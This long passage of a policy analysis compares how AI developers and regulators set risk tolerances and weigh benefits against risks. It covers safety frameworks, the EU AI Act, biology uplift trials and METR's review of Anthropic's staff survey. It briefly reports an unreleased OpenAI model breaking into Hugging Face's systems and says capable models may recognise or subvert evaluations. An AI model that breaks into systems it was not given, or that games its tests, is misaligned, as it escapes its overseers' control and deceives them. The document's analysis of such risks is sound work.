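| xAI (August 2025) | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure | Size of harm |

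OpenAI and xAI state how much harm would count as severe, but not the probability of such harm at which they would stop. An attack that killed 150 people would exceed xAI's figure but fall far short of OpenAI's. Google DeepMind does not define "heightened risk" or "severe harm". It sets capability levels for the danger that a model pursues its own aims, but says it attaches no risk acceptance criteria to these levels because they are exploratory.

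OpenAI's version may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the document. By then, OpenAI had found that Astra might reach the Critical level, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the most recent of the five and has the most detailed thresholds. For each of the four, Anthropic sets out its own plans in one column of a table and, in another, what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low:

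- **Known types of chemical and biological weapons.** A model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The developer should then make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether they use the product or steal the model.
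- **New types of such weapons.** Here the model can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, and the weapons could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. The developer should make the same argument about well-resourced attackers.
- **Misaligned systems in important positions.** These are AI systems with enough access and independence that they could plausibly carry out sabotage, deliberately or inadvertently, and so make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. The developer should argue that they will not.
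- **Automated research.** A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI systems are doing the research. The required arguments then extend to attackers with the backing of leading states and to malicious employees, including the chief executive.

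Anthropic's standard for weapons uses the phrase "significantly more likely", which makes it a risk threshold without a number. In the worked example, the model raises a group's chance of success from 0.5% to 2%. Readers could differ on whether that increase is significant, because it is fourfold but still leaves the group with a 98% chance of failure. Anthropic acknowledges that people may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment.

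Both Anthropic and OpenAI use numbers for automated research. Stelling and colleagues report that OpenAI's threshold for models that improve AI is progress equal to a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company can put a number on the pace of its own research because it can measure it. But a faster pace is only a proxy for harm, and neither company converts it into a probability that something goes wrong.

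The five developers also differ in how they treat benefits. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and why, but it doesn't set a required ratio of benefit to risk. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI aims to "sufficiently minimize" the risks of severe harm, a standard that refers only to risks. Meta has said that it hopes its framework will encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits. xAI writes that it may temporarily shut down a system whose risks are "material and unjustifiable", which implies that some risks are justifiable, presumably by benefits. In its general AI principles of 2018, Google promised to proceed with a materially risky application only where it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Koessler and colleagues call this a risk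 threshold, though a very vague one.

### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve companies that had signed the Seoul commitments; six other signatories had not published one. They derived 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Each framework was scored on each criterion from 0 per cent, if the company did not mention the subject, to 100 per cent, if it met the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher first scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

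The median total was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Meta scored 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

The companies did especially badly at stating how much risk they would accept. The highest scores for setting a risk tolerance were 22 per cent for Meta, 16 per cent for OpenAI and 13 per cent for xAI. Most companies described their tolerance in words to at least some extent, and Meta scored 75 per cent for listing the outcomes it wants to prevent. But none combined a severity with a probability. The highest score on that criterion was 10 per cent, which Meta received only for hoping that people would learn to quantify risks and benefits. Scores were also close to zero for consulting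 outsiders about the tolerance and for explaining any departure from industry norms.

Similarly, no company published a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a rule that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to bypass them may succeed. In the worked example, the equivalent would be a board that adopted neither the one-in-10,000 figure nor the one-in-2,000 figure.

AI companies can learn less from one another about setting a risk tolerance than about governance. A company that combined the best governance practices of all of them would score 75 per cent, so one that lacks an independent risk officer can find a rival that has something similar. For risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting the tolerance, the combined best practices would score only 39 per cent. A developer that wanted to state its tolerance as a probability would have to look to other industries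 for an example.

These scores measure what companies have written down, so a company can score badly despite careful internal practices if its document is short, or score well for detailed promises that it breaks. The criteria also give credit for any threshold, even one too high to catch a dangerous model. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and call their benchmark aspirational. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Other assessments rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. Anthropic's score applies to version 2.2 of its policy. The low marks for probabilities are harder to dispute than the rankings, because anyone can check whether a document contains a probability.

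### What European law requires

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants. It requires providers to manage risks so that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The Act does not define "acceptable" with a probability or a severity. The provider runs the risk management process, so it makes the judgement first, and an authority may question it later.

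Different articles of the Act cover general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Koessler and colleagues consider such a compute threshold a useful first filter because a company can measure computation before a model is finished. However, they think it is too remote from actual harm to determine whether a release is acceptable. Companies whose models exceed the threshold must assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025.

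The Code goes further than the Seoul commitments. For each systemic risk it identifies, a company that signs must define risk tiers and explain how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of model capabilities, though the company may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. At least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The company may use other criteria for a risk that tiers do not suit, except for the four risks that the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also justify why its method keeps the risks acceptable.

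When the company applies its criteria, it must leave a safety margin for ways the assessment could be wrong: the model may become more capable after testing, the testers may have failed to bring out its full abilities, or attackers may get round the safeguards. Suppose the developer in the worked example finds that attackers have broken through its earlier safeguards twice as often as its tests predicted. To have reasonable confidence in a true rate of one group in 2,000, it should then require a test result of one in 4,000. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must not go ahead until it has taken measures to make it acceptable.

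A company could still comply without naming a probability of harm, because it can define every tier by what a model can do. The duty to justify its tiers may put more pressure on it than the tiers themselves. Stelling and colleagues found no company that had shown in advance that its thresholds and safeguards would keep risk within a stated tolerance. Google DeepMind came closest, scoring 50 per cent for explaining how its security levels relate to particular threats.

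The law has had some effect on which risks companies cover. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations in Europe and California, which covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach and that some of its internal practices go beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate documents. Outsiders who want to know what such a company considers unacceptable may therefore have to compare two documents with different lists of risks.

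### Why developers avoid numbers

Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance, in much detail, which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will then be needed, mainly because the technology is changing too fast. It therefore asks for a strong argument that a system is safe and lets the developer decide how to make that argument. The pace of change is a good reason not to fix a list of tests, but a weaker reason to leave out the acceptable level of harm. The board in the worked example could keep its limit of one in 10,000 even if its engineers replaced every test and safeguard.

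Anthropic's policy has always relied on some acceptable level of risk. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the first version set out the safeguards needed at each level of capability to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place. It argues that total risk depends on several developers, so one company's restraint might only give the lead to less careful rivals. That argument concerns what a company should do when it exceeds a limit. The company could still publish the limit and report that it had exceeded it.

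A more basic objection is that a number would be falsely precise. In the worked example, plausible errors in two inputs moved the requirement from one group in 20 to one in 200,000, so a company that announced "one in 2,000" would be claiming knowledge it does not have. Koessler and colleagues agree that unreliable estimates are the strongest argument against relying on risk thresholds, but they reply that companies accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, whether or not they write it down. Stelling and colleagues argue that a written limit also lets outsiders see when a company has relaxed it. Without one, a company can relax its safeguards a little with each release and claim each time that the risk is acceptable.

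Some people also object that a general-purpose model is like electricity, and that its makers cannot foresee all its uses and should not answer for every one. Koessler and colleagues take this objection seriously but conclude that regulators should specify which harms count. They would start with single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no downstream company could be held responsible. An attack on hospitals by someone using the developer's own product would qualify, while job losses from automation might not.

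Companies may also be tempted to cheat on numerical limits. If an estimate above one in 10,000 would delay a profitable release, the estimators will be under pressure to produce a lower one, and with inputs this uncertain they could do so without obviously lying. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and giving each of them only one step of the risk model. An assessor who estimates only how many groups will try cannot easily steer the final result. Companies face the same temptation with capability thresholds, because they can change them. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Its model Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published the following month, no longer included them. The timing does not prove that xAI removed them because Grok 4 had exceeded them, but nobody can now hold the company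 to them.

Publishing a number could also hurt the company. A developer that wrote "we accept a one in 10,000 chance each year of helping to kill 1,000 people" would see the sentence quoted in newspapers and, after an attack, in court. Stelling and colleagues reply that this exposure is part of the accountability the frameworks are meant to provide. Their reply is fair to the public but unlikely to persuade a company whose rivals publish no such number. A company can also revise its own policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal comment on Anthropic's changes, Holden Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise its commitments, even though people often got the impression that it had bound itself.

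For these reasons, there is a stronger case for a public authority to set the limit than for each developer to do so. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives, because the people at risk are mostly outside the company. Anthropic also thinks that third parties should ideally decide which safety arguments are adequate. But those third parties would need a limit too. To judge whether the argument for the hacking model's safeguards is strong enough, a regulator must decide whether the safeguards may let through one group in 2,000 or one in 200 million.

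## How well the risks and benefits of frontier AI can be estimated

After choosing a risk limit, a regulator still needs an estimate of a particular model's risk to compare with that limit. Older industries have methods for replacing many of the guesses in the worked example with evidence, but those methods depend on records that AI developers mostly do not have.

### What a usable estimate contains

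An estimate can support a decision only if it includes a scenario (one particular path to harm), a probability over a stated period, a severity, and a range that shows how far off the figures might be. An engineer estimating how often a hospital will lose all its power can get most of this from records. If the public supply fails about once every two years, and the backup generator failed to start in 2 of its last 100 tests, the hospital will lose all power about once in 100 years. With only 100 tests, the generator's true failure rate could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 7 per cent, so the range is from about once in 800 years to once in 30.

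Engineers set out this kind of calculation as a fault tree, which starts from the failure and works back to its causes. The hospital goes dark only if the supply and the generator both fail, so the engineer multiplies the two probabilities. The generator fails if its battery is flat or its fuel has run out, so the engineer adds those probabilities and subtracts the chance of both. An event tree works forward from the failure to its consequences. If staff restore power within ten minutes nine times in ten, a longer cut happens about once in 1,000 years, and the engineer can then estimate how many patients on ventilators it would kill. If the failures share a cause, such as a flood that knocks out both the supply and the generator, multiplying their probabilities gives far too low an answer.

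There is no record of AI-assisted attacks that killed 1,000 people. Attackers also adapt. Criminals who read that a filter stops 99 attempts in 100 will look for the one that works, whereas publishing a generator's failure rate does not make the generator less reliable. A developer may also replace an AI model within months, before anyone has gathered much data on it, while a generator stays in service for decades.

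Even the list of scenarios is incomplete. Ziosi and colleagues call existing frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, partly because a frontier model's abilities depend on the instructions people give it and the tools they connect to it. They add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. An estimate of total risk that leaves out scenarios will be too low, however careful the rest of the estimate is.

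### From a test score to a probability of harm

Developers do have test results, and much of the argument about AI risk concerns what follows from them. For a biological attack, the reasoning from a score to a number of deaths has at least five steps:

| From | To | Why the step may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | What the model can do | The test is too easy, the model recognises it, or the testers did not bring out its full ability |
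| What the model can do | How much it helps a person | A novice may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next |
| Help with one task | Success in a whole attack | Tests use harmless substitutes and leave out months of work |
| Chance of success | Number of successful attacks | Nobody knows how many people will try or get past the safeguards |
| Successful attack | Deaths and damage | There are few past cases, and much depends on the response |

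The first of these steps has become weaker as models have improved. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, includes results from a virology test on which human experts score 22.1 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time, scored 48.3 per cent, and the much older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 39.7 per cent. Because every model beats the experts, the test no longer separates models that need strong safeguards from those that don't, and Anthropic now reports the score only to follow the trend. A model might also behave differently if it recognises a test, and Anthropic warns that more capable models may be better able to subvert its evaluations.

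Anthropic has also tried to measure how much a model helps people. In a trial of its earlier model Claude Opus 4, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Graders gave an average of 63 per cent to participants with the model and 25 per cent to those with only the internet, a ratio of 2.53. The company had set 2.8 as the threshold for stronger safeguards. But it gave a margin of 13 points either way on the 63 per cent, so even if the 25 per cent was exact, the ratio could have been anything from 2 to 3. Anthropic was not comfortable ruling out the need for the stronger safeguards, and it applied them.

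That was a sensible use of an uncertain result. But the 2.53 is a ratio of marks, and it would be a mistake to use it in a calculation as though the model had made a successful attack 2.53 times as likely. Every plan contained a critical failure, so perhaps none would have worked. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to estimate from these scores how much the model would help a real attacker over several months. It doesn't know how skilled the attackers would be, it can test only stand-ins for the dangerous tasks, and experts disagree about how much depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing the work.

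### A laboratory trial that fits two ratings

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' usual filters for dangerous requests removed. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

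The main measure was whether people completed all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. But with so few successes in either group, the trial could also have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

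The researchers therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a further analysis, which they had not planned in advance. It suggests that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with anything from AI making success about a quarter less likely to making it more than two and a half times as likely.

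A developer could cite this trial to support a "low risk" rating. AI did not significantly improve results on the main measure, about 95 per cent of the novices failed even with the materials and equipment provided, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice such errors.

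Someone who thinks the risk is high could cite the same trial. The group with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 68.8 per cent of its members succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group. The interval also includes a large effect. If ten groups a year tried to make such a weapon, each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI, and (a big assumption) the ratio for a typical task held for a whole attack, then at the pooled estimate of 1.42 the model would add about 4 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a disaster. That is four times the limit that the imaginary board adopted. At the top of the interval the model would add about 16 in 10,000, and at the bottom it would reduce the chance by nearly 3 in 10,000.

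The trial also reflects AI as of mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 with about two weeks of the experiment left, and Anthropic was selling Claude Opus 4.6 by the time the results were published. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate, since later models and better tools could help novices more. But real attackers would have to find their own laboratory and materials and combine all the steps, which the participants did not have to do.

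### Sixteen employees and a "very low" risk

The February report also covered the danger that AI could automate research and development, speeding it up enough to upset the balance of power between countries or produce dangerous technology faster than anyone could control it. Anthropic judged the risk of such a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or from any of Anthropic's less capable models, to be very low, because Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate research fully.

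Anthropic's tests did little to show whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set. On another set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic would have ruled out that it was equal to an entry-level researcher if it had scored below 0.6. The set's designer had chosen that threshold by judgement. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether the model had a better than even chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to the software and tools around it. According to the report, none of them thought so.

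METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this argument with access to some unpublished material. It published its conclusions in May 2026 in two versions, one of which allowed for corrections it expected from Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more doubtful about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. METR found no sign of strong pressure, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It objects that following up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk could push the result downwards.

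The range of possible answers was a more serious problem, because the lowest probability staff could choose was "unlikely", which meant anything under 50 per cent. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40 per cent would have produced the same result as sixteen who each put it at one in a thousand, but only the second group's view would support a rating of "very low". Staff could also see from the survey's title and introduction that it would help decide whether the model needed a higher safety level, and METR thinks this may have nudged them towards lower answers.

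METR doubts that people can judge how much AI speeds up their own work. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers took about 19 per cent longer on their tasks when they could use the AI tools of the time, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster.

Anthropic had considered whether AI could fully automate research, but had missed that progress could speed up dramatically well before that, for example if AI ran every experiment while people only chose the direction. METR also thought Anthropic was probably right to assume that AI research would be automated earlier than research in other dangerous fields, but wanted it to argue for that assumption.

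Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, of the model automating a key field of research. The second kind of evidence became available only after Anthropic had taken the risk of releasing the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, had come to a similarly mixed view, that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its system for deciding had broken down, and that other companies' systems were worse.

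METR sent Anthropic its objections in March and expected the company to clarify that one person had not answered the question and that the survey had referred only to "modest" improvements in the surrounding software. Neither correction deals with the 50 per cent problem or the gap in the argument. By August 2026, according to a news report on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic still rated the risk as low but was less confident, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

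### Numbers built from expert judgement

Where records are missing, risk analysts ask experts for estimates in a structured way. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack, from fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, they estimated the loss without AI and then the loss when attackers have it, with this formula:

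*expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, they split it into steps, such as getting into a network and then spreading through it, and multiplied the chances of completing each step once the attacker has completed the one before. Small improvements at each step can therefore raise the overall chance of success a lot. If AI raises the chance of completing each step of a five-step attack from 80 to 90 per cent, the chance of completing all five rises from 33 to 59 per cent.

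To connect these factors to test scores, Murray and colleagues showed experts hacking tasks from two public tests and asked what each factor would be if attackers had a model that could solve a given task. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked on one scenario, in which criminals lock the files of a small or medium-sized business and demand a ransom. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a confidence level, then discussed the answers with the others and estimated again. This one scenario required about 50 such sets of answers from each expert.

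The experts' ranges affect the result as much as their best guesses do. For quantities such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues average the lowest, most likely and highest values, counting the most likely four times. If the most likely number is 3 and the range runs from 1 to 50, the average is (1 + 4 × 3 + 50) ÷ 6, or 10.5, more than three times the best guess. A computer then draws values at random from one expert's ranges, multiplies them, and repeats this many times across all the experts to produce a spread of possible losses.

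Because this takes experts weeks or months, Murray and colleagues had a language model play five imaginary experts for all nine scenarios, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values. In seven scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss. It appeared to reduce the loss in the other two, ransom attacks on large companies and state espionage, but this may be partly an artefact, because the imaginary experts gave narrower ranges than those used for the estimates without AI.

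Both human experts and machine-simulated experts made estimates for the ransom scenario for smaller businesses, so the two can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences multiplied in the total, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times as high. A few extreme values also raised the human average so much that it lay above the middle half of the human estimates. If the simulated experts' estimates were too low in every scenario, the totals for the other eight scenarios are too low as well.

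Human experts can also be wrong. Before the biology trial, specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12 per cent of novices without AI and 27 per cent of those with it would complete the central tasks. They overestimated both rates, and AI did not double the success rate as they had expected. But growing cells proved much easier for beginners than expected, so simply scaling down expert forecasts would not correct them.

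Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet. They published the figures so that experts can see where they disagree with each other. Two people who both call a risk "serious" may not discover that one expects ten attackers and the other a thousand, but they will if they have to enter their estimates into the same formula.

### What developers know about benefits

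An estimate of benefits needs the same four parts as an estimate of harm, but developers have much more data on benefits. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), for example, covers about 400,000 sessions in which people used its programming assistant between October 2025 and April 2026, and nothing comparable exists for misuse. The paper counts a session as successful if the person accomplished what they set out to do.

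Even when a session succeeds, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The person might have done the same work without AI in only slightly more time, or the finished program might be of little use. Anthropic also asked the 16 employees it surveyed how much more productive the model made them, and their answers ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100. The programmers in METR's study were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. If this kind of error is a reason to distrust the employees' answers about risk, it is also a reason to distrust their answers about productivity.

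Developers have to forecast much of a model's benefit, as the flaw-finding model illustrates. If customers use it to find 10,000 flaws in hospital software in a year, the developer can count the flaws, but it has to estimate the benefit, which is the number of attacks prevented by repairing them. Suppose hospitals repair half of the flaws. If criminals would otherwise have exploited one in 1,000 of the repaired flaws, the model prevents five attacks a year, but if they would have exploited one in 100,000, it prevents one attack every twenty years. The developer has no better evidence for this fraction than for how many groups will misuse the model.

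A developer also has to choose a baseline. If a rival's product would have found 9,000 of the flaws anyway, the release adds only 1,000. A developer that counts only its marginal risk, because rivals' models already help criminals, should count only its marginal benefit too. The biology trial is evidence of both benefit and risk, because help that gets a would-be attacker further in the laboratory also gets an honest student further. A company can't consistently use the top of the trial's interval for its benefits to education and the bottom for its risks.

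The largest benefits that developers hope for, such as new medicines and faster economic growth, lie mostly in the future and depend on clinical trials, factories and laws as well as on AI. An estimate of total benefit would have to combine these with the hours that users save today. Few developers attempt one, and fewer still would compare it with an estimate of risk. To do so, they would have to publish the risk estimate, find a common unit for saved hours and lost lives, and weigh small daily benefits against a disaster that may never happen.

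### When a rough number helps and when it misleads

A rough estimate is good enough when every value in its range leads to the same decision. If the board's limit is one in 10,000 and the estimates run from one in 100 to one in 1,000, the developer should not release the model, whichever estimate is right. Rough estimates also work well for comparing safeguards. A filter that lets through one group in 2,000 leaves a quarter as much risk as one that lets through one in 500. This holds whether ten groups try or a thousand, because the number of groups is the same for both filters.

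A risk estimate misleads when its range includes the limit and the developer reports only the middle of the range. An estimate of one in 20,000 looks safe against a limit of one in 10,000, but if it could be wrong by a factor of ten, the true risk may be five times the limit. Readers can also forget the conditions behind a figure and, years later, quote the biology trial's figure of 1.4 for models that did not exist at the time of the trial.

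Many organisations avoid numerical estimates by using a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described its faults in a 2008 paper, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* For example, a grid might give likelihood one point below 1 per cent a year, two points from 1 to 10 per cent and three above that. It might give severity one point for up to 10 deaths, two for 11 to 100 and three for more. People usually multiply the points, so a 2 per cent chance of 20 deaths scores four and a 0.9 per cent chance of 900 deaths scores three. But the first risk has 0.4 expected deaths a year and the second has 8.1, so the grid gives the higher score to a risk about twenty times smaller.

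The top severity box in a risk matrix has no upper limit, so an accident that kills 200 people gets the same severity score as a pandemic that kills 20 million. This matters a great deal for frontier AI, where the debate is mostly about the most severe harms. A manager can also lower a score by splitting one risk into several smaller ones that each fall into a milder box. Cox showed that when severe harms tend to be rare, as they often are, a matrix can rank risks less accurately than chance would.

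Ratings in words have some of the same faults. In Anthropic's survey, "unlikely" covered everything from zero to just under 50 per cent. In August 2026, after incidents in cybersecurity tests, the company raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It added that its arguments probably still supported the old rating of "very low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* interprets the change as a response to uncertainty rather than to new evidence. The new rating alone does not show whether Anthropic thought a catastrophe was much more likely, or thought it about as likely as before but was much less sure.

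## How benefits are weighed against risks

An organisation that has estimated a project's risks and benefits still needs a rule for combining them. The simplest rule is to multiply each possible gain and loss by its probability, add up the results, and go ahead if the total is positive. Regulators of medicines, radiation and factories each use some version of this rule but also limit what it can justify.

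### Expected value and the size of the loss

A project with a 90 per cent chance of gaining £100 million and a 10 per cent chance of losing £400 million has an expected value of 0.9 × £100 million − 0.1 × £400 million, or £50 million. A firm that could run the project 1,000 times would win about 900 times, lose about 100 times, and make an average of about £50 million per run.

A firm that runs the project only once will never see the average. If it starts with £500 million, it will finish with either £600 million or £100 million, and the second outcome may mean closing most of its business. Economists represent this aversion to risk with a utility function, a formula for how much each level of wealth is worth to its owner. A common choice is the logarithm, which makes halving a firm's wealth as bad as doubling it is good. The firm's expected utility is then:

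*0.9 × ln 600 + 0.1 × ln 100 ≈ 6.218*

A certain £501.6 million has the same utility, so the project is worth only about £1.6 million to this firm. The answer depends heavily on how rich the firm is:

| Wealth at the start (£ million) | Wealth after a loss (£ million) | What the project is worth (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,600 | 47.6 |
| 500 | 100 | 1.6 |
| 490 | 90 | −1.1 |
| 300 | Bankrupt, with £100 million unpaid | Beyond the firm's capacity |

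The logarithm is an assumption, and directors more willing to take risks would value the project more highly. But the project would still give the firm with £300 million a one-in-ten chance of bankruptcy, because the possible loss exceeds its risk capacity. Its owners might want to go ahead anyway, because creditors would bear the £100 million the firm couldn't pay, which raises the owners' expected gain from £50 million to £60 million.

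Governments have a better reason than single firms to use expected values. They oversee thousands of roads and workplaces where accidents are mostly independent, so good and bad luck tend to average out. This averaging fails when one event could cause most of the harm. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), thinks society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. HSE wants operators to take this into account but has not settled on a formula. In *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for inspectors of major chemical sites, HSE preferred to use unweighted expected deaths because research had questioned the mathematical weighting of large accidents.

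### What preventing a death is worth

Cost-benefit analysis applies the same kind of sum to effects that have no market price by converting them into money. For safety measures, analysts need a price for a small change in the risk of death. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay £2 million, and removing the risk would prevent one death on average. Economists call the £2 million the value of a statistical life, and British officials call it the value of preventing a fatality.

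This figure is not the price of a particular person's life, so nobody tells the rescuers of a trapped miner to stop when they have spent £2 million. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, its 2001 account of how it makes decisions, used a value of about £1 million, taken from the appraisal of new road schemes. By 2008 the usual figure was about £1.65 million. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* doubles the value for deaths from cancer and lists smaller sums for injuries, from £300 for cuts and bruises to £207,200 for a permanently incapacitating injury, at 2003 prices.

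Using the same monetary values for safety benefits across government can save lives. If one department spends £10 million to prevent one death on the railways, while another rejects road improvements that would prevent a death for every £1 million, moving the £10 million to the roads would prevent ten deaths instead of one. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* predicts that more consistent values will increase spending on some risks and reduce it where the benefits do not justify the costs.

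HSE also acknowledges that this method puts no upper limit on risk, so a project could expose ten people to almost certain death and still pass if it earned enough money. HSE adds that some people consider certain hazards morally unacceptable whatever the benefits, and that the total does not show whether the people who benefit are the ones at risk. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for frontier AI because it works badly where uncertainty is high and safety is critical, and handles public goods and unquantifiable harms poorly.

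### When benefits can excuse a medical risk

Medical device manufacturers may use benefits to justify risks only late in the risk management process. Under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for these devices, they first choose safety measures, then implement them, then evaluate the residual risk, and only then conduct a benefit-risk analysis (ISO, 2019). According to draft guidance quoted in Medtech Insight's *Benefit-Risk Is Front-And-Center In Latest Revision Of International Risk Management Standard*, a manufacturer may use this last step for a risk that fails the criteria in its own plan and that it cannot practicably reduce further.

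Suppose a company makes an implanted heart pump, and its plan allows blood clots from the pump to kill no more than 1 patient in 1,000 a year. Its engineers change the coating and the shape of the blades until no further change helps, but clots still kill 5 in 1,000. Without the pump, 250 of those 1,000 patients would die within the year, whereas 100 die with it, including the 5 killed by clots. The company can argue that this benefit outweighs the risk from clots, even though the risk exceeds the plan's limit. It could not have used the 150 lives saved to justify skipping the new coating, nor could it make the same argument for patients who would do as well on tablets.

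The standard requires this analysis only for individual risks that fail the criteria, though Outsourced Pharma (2021) notes that some regulators may want it for every risk. The company must then judge all the remaining risks together. BSI's *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971* explains that several small risks can add up to an unexpectedly big one, and that a single safety measure may guard against two dangers at once.

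European law is stricter about when a manufacturer may stop adding safety measures. According to BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices*, the manufacturer must continue until further measures would no longer reduce the risk or would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. A thicker casing, for example, might worsen that balance if it made the pump too big for small patients. On this reading, a manufacturer may not stop just because further measures are expensive.

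The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs benefits against risks for every new drug, because all drugs can have adverse effects. FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains that a drug counts as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks, but the company must also provide substantial evidence that the drug works. Reviewers fill in a table with rows for the disease, the current treatments, the benefits, and the risks and ways of managing them. One column is for evidence and uncertainties, and the other is for conclusions and reasons (Prometrika, *Benefit-Risk Assessments for New Drug and Biological Products*). Reviewers must record why they reached their judgement and which gaps in the evidence they accepted, but the table does not produce a score.

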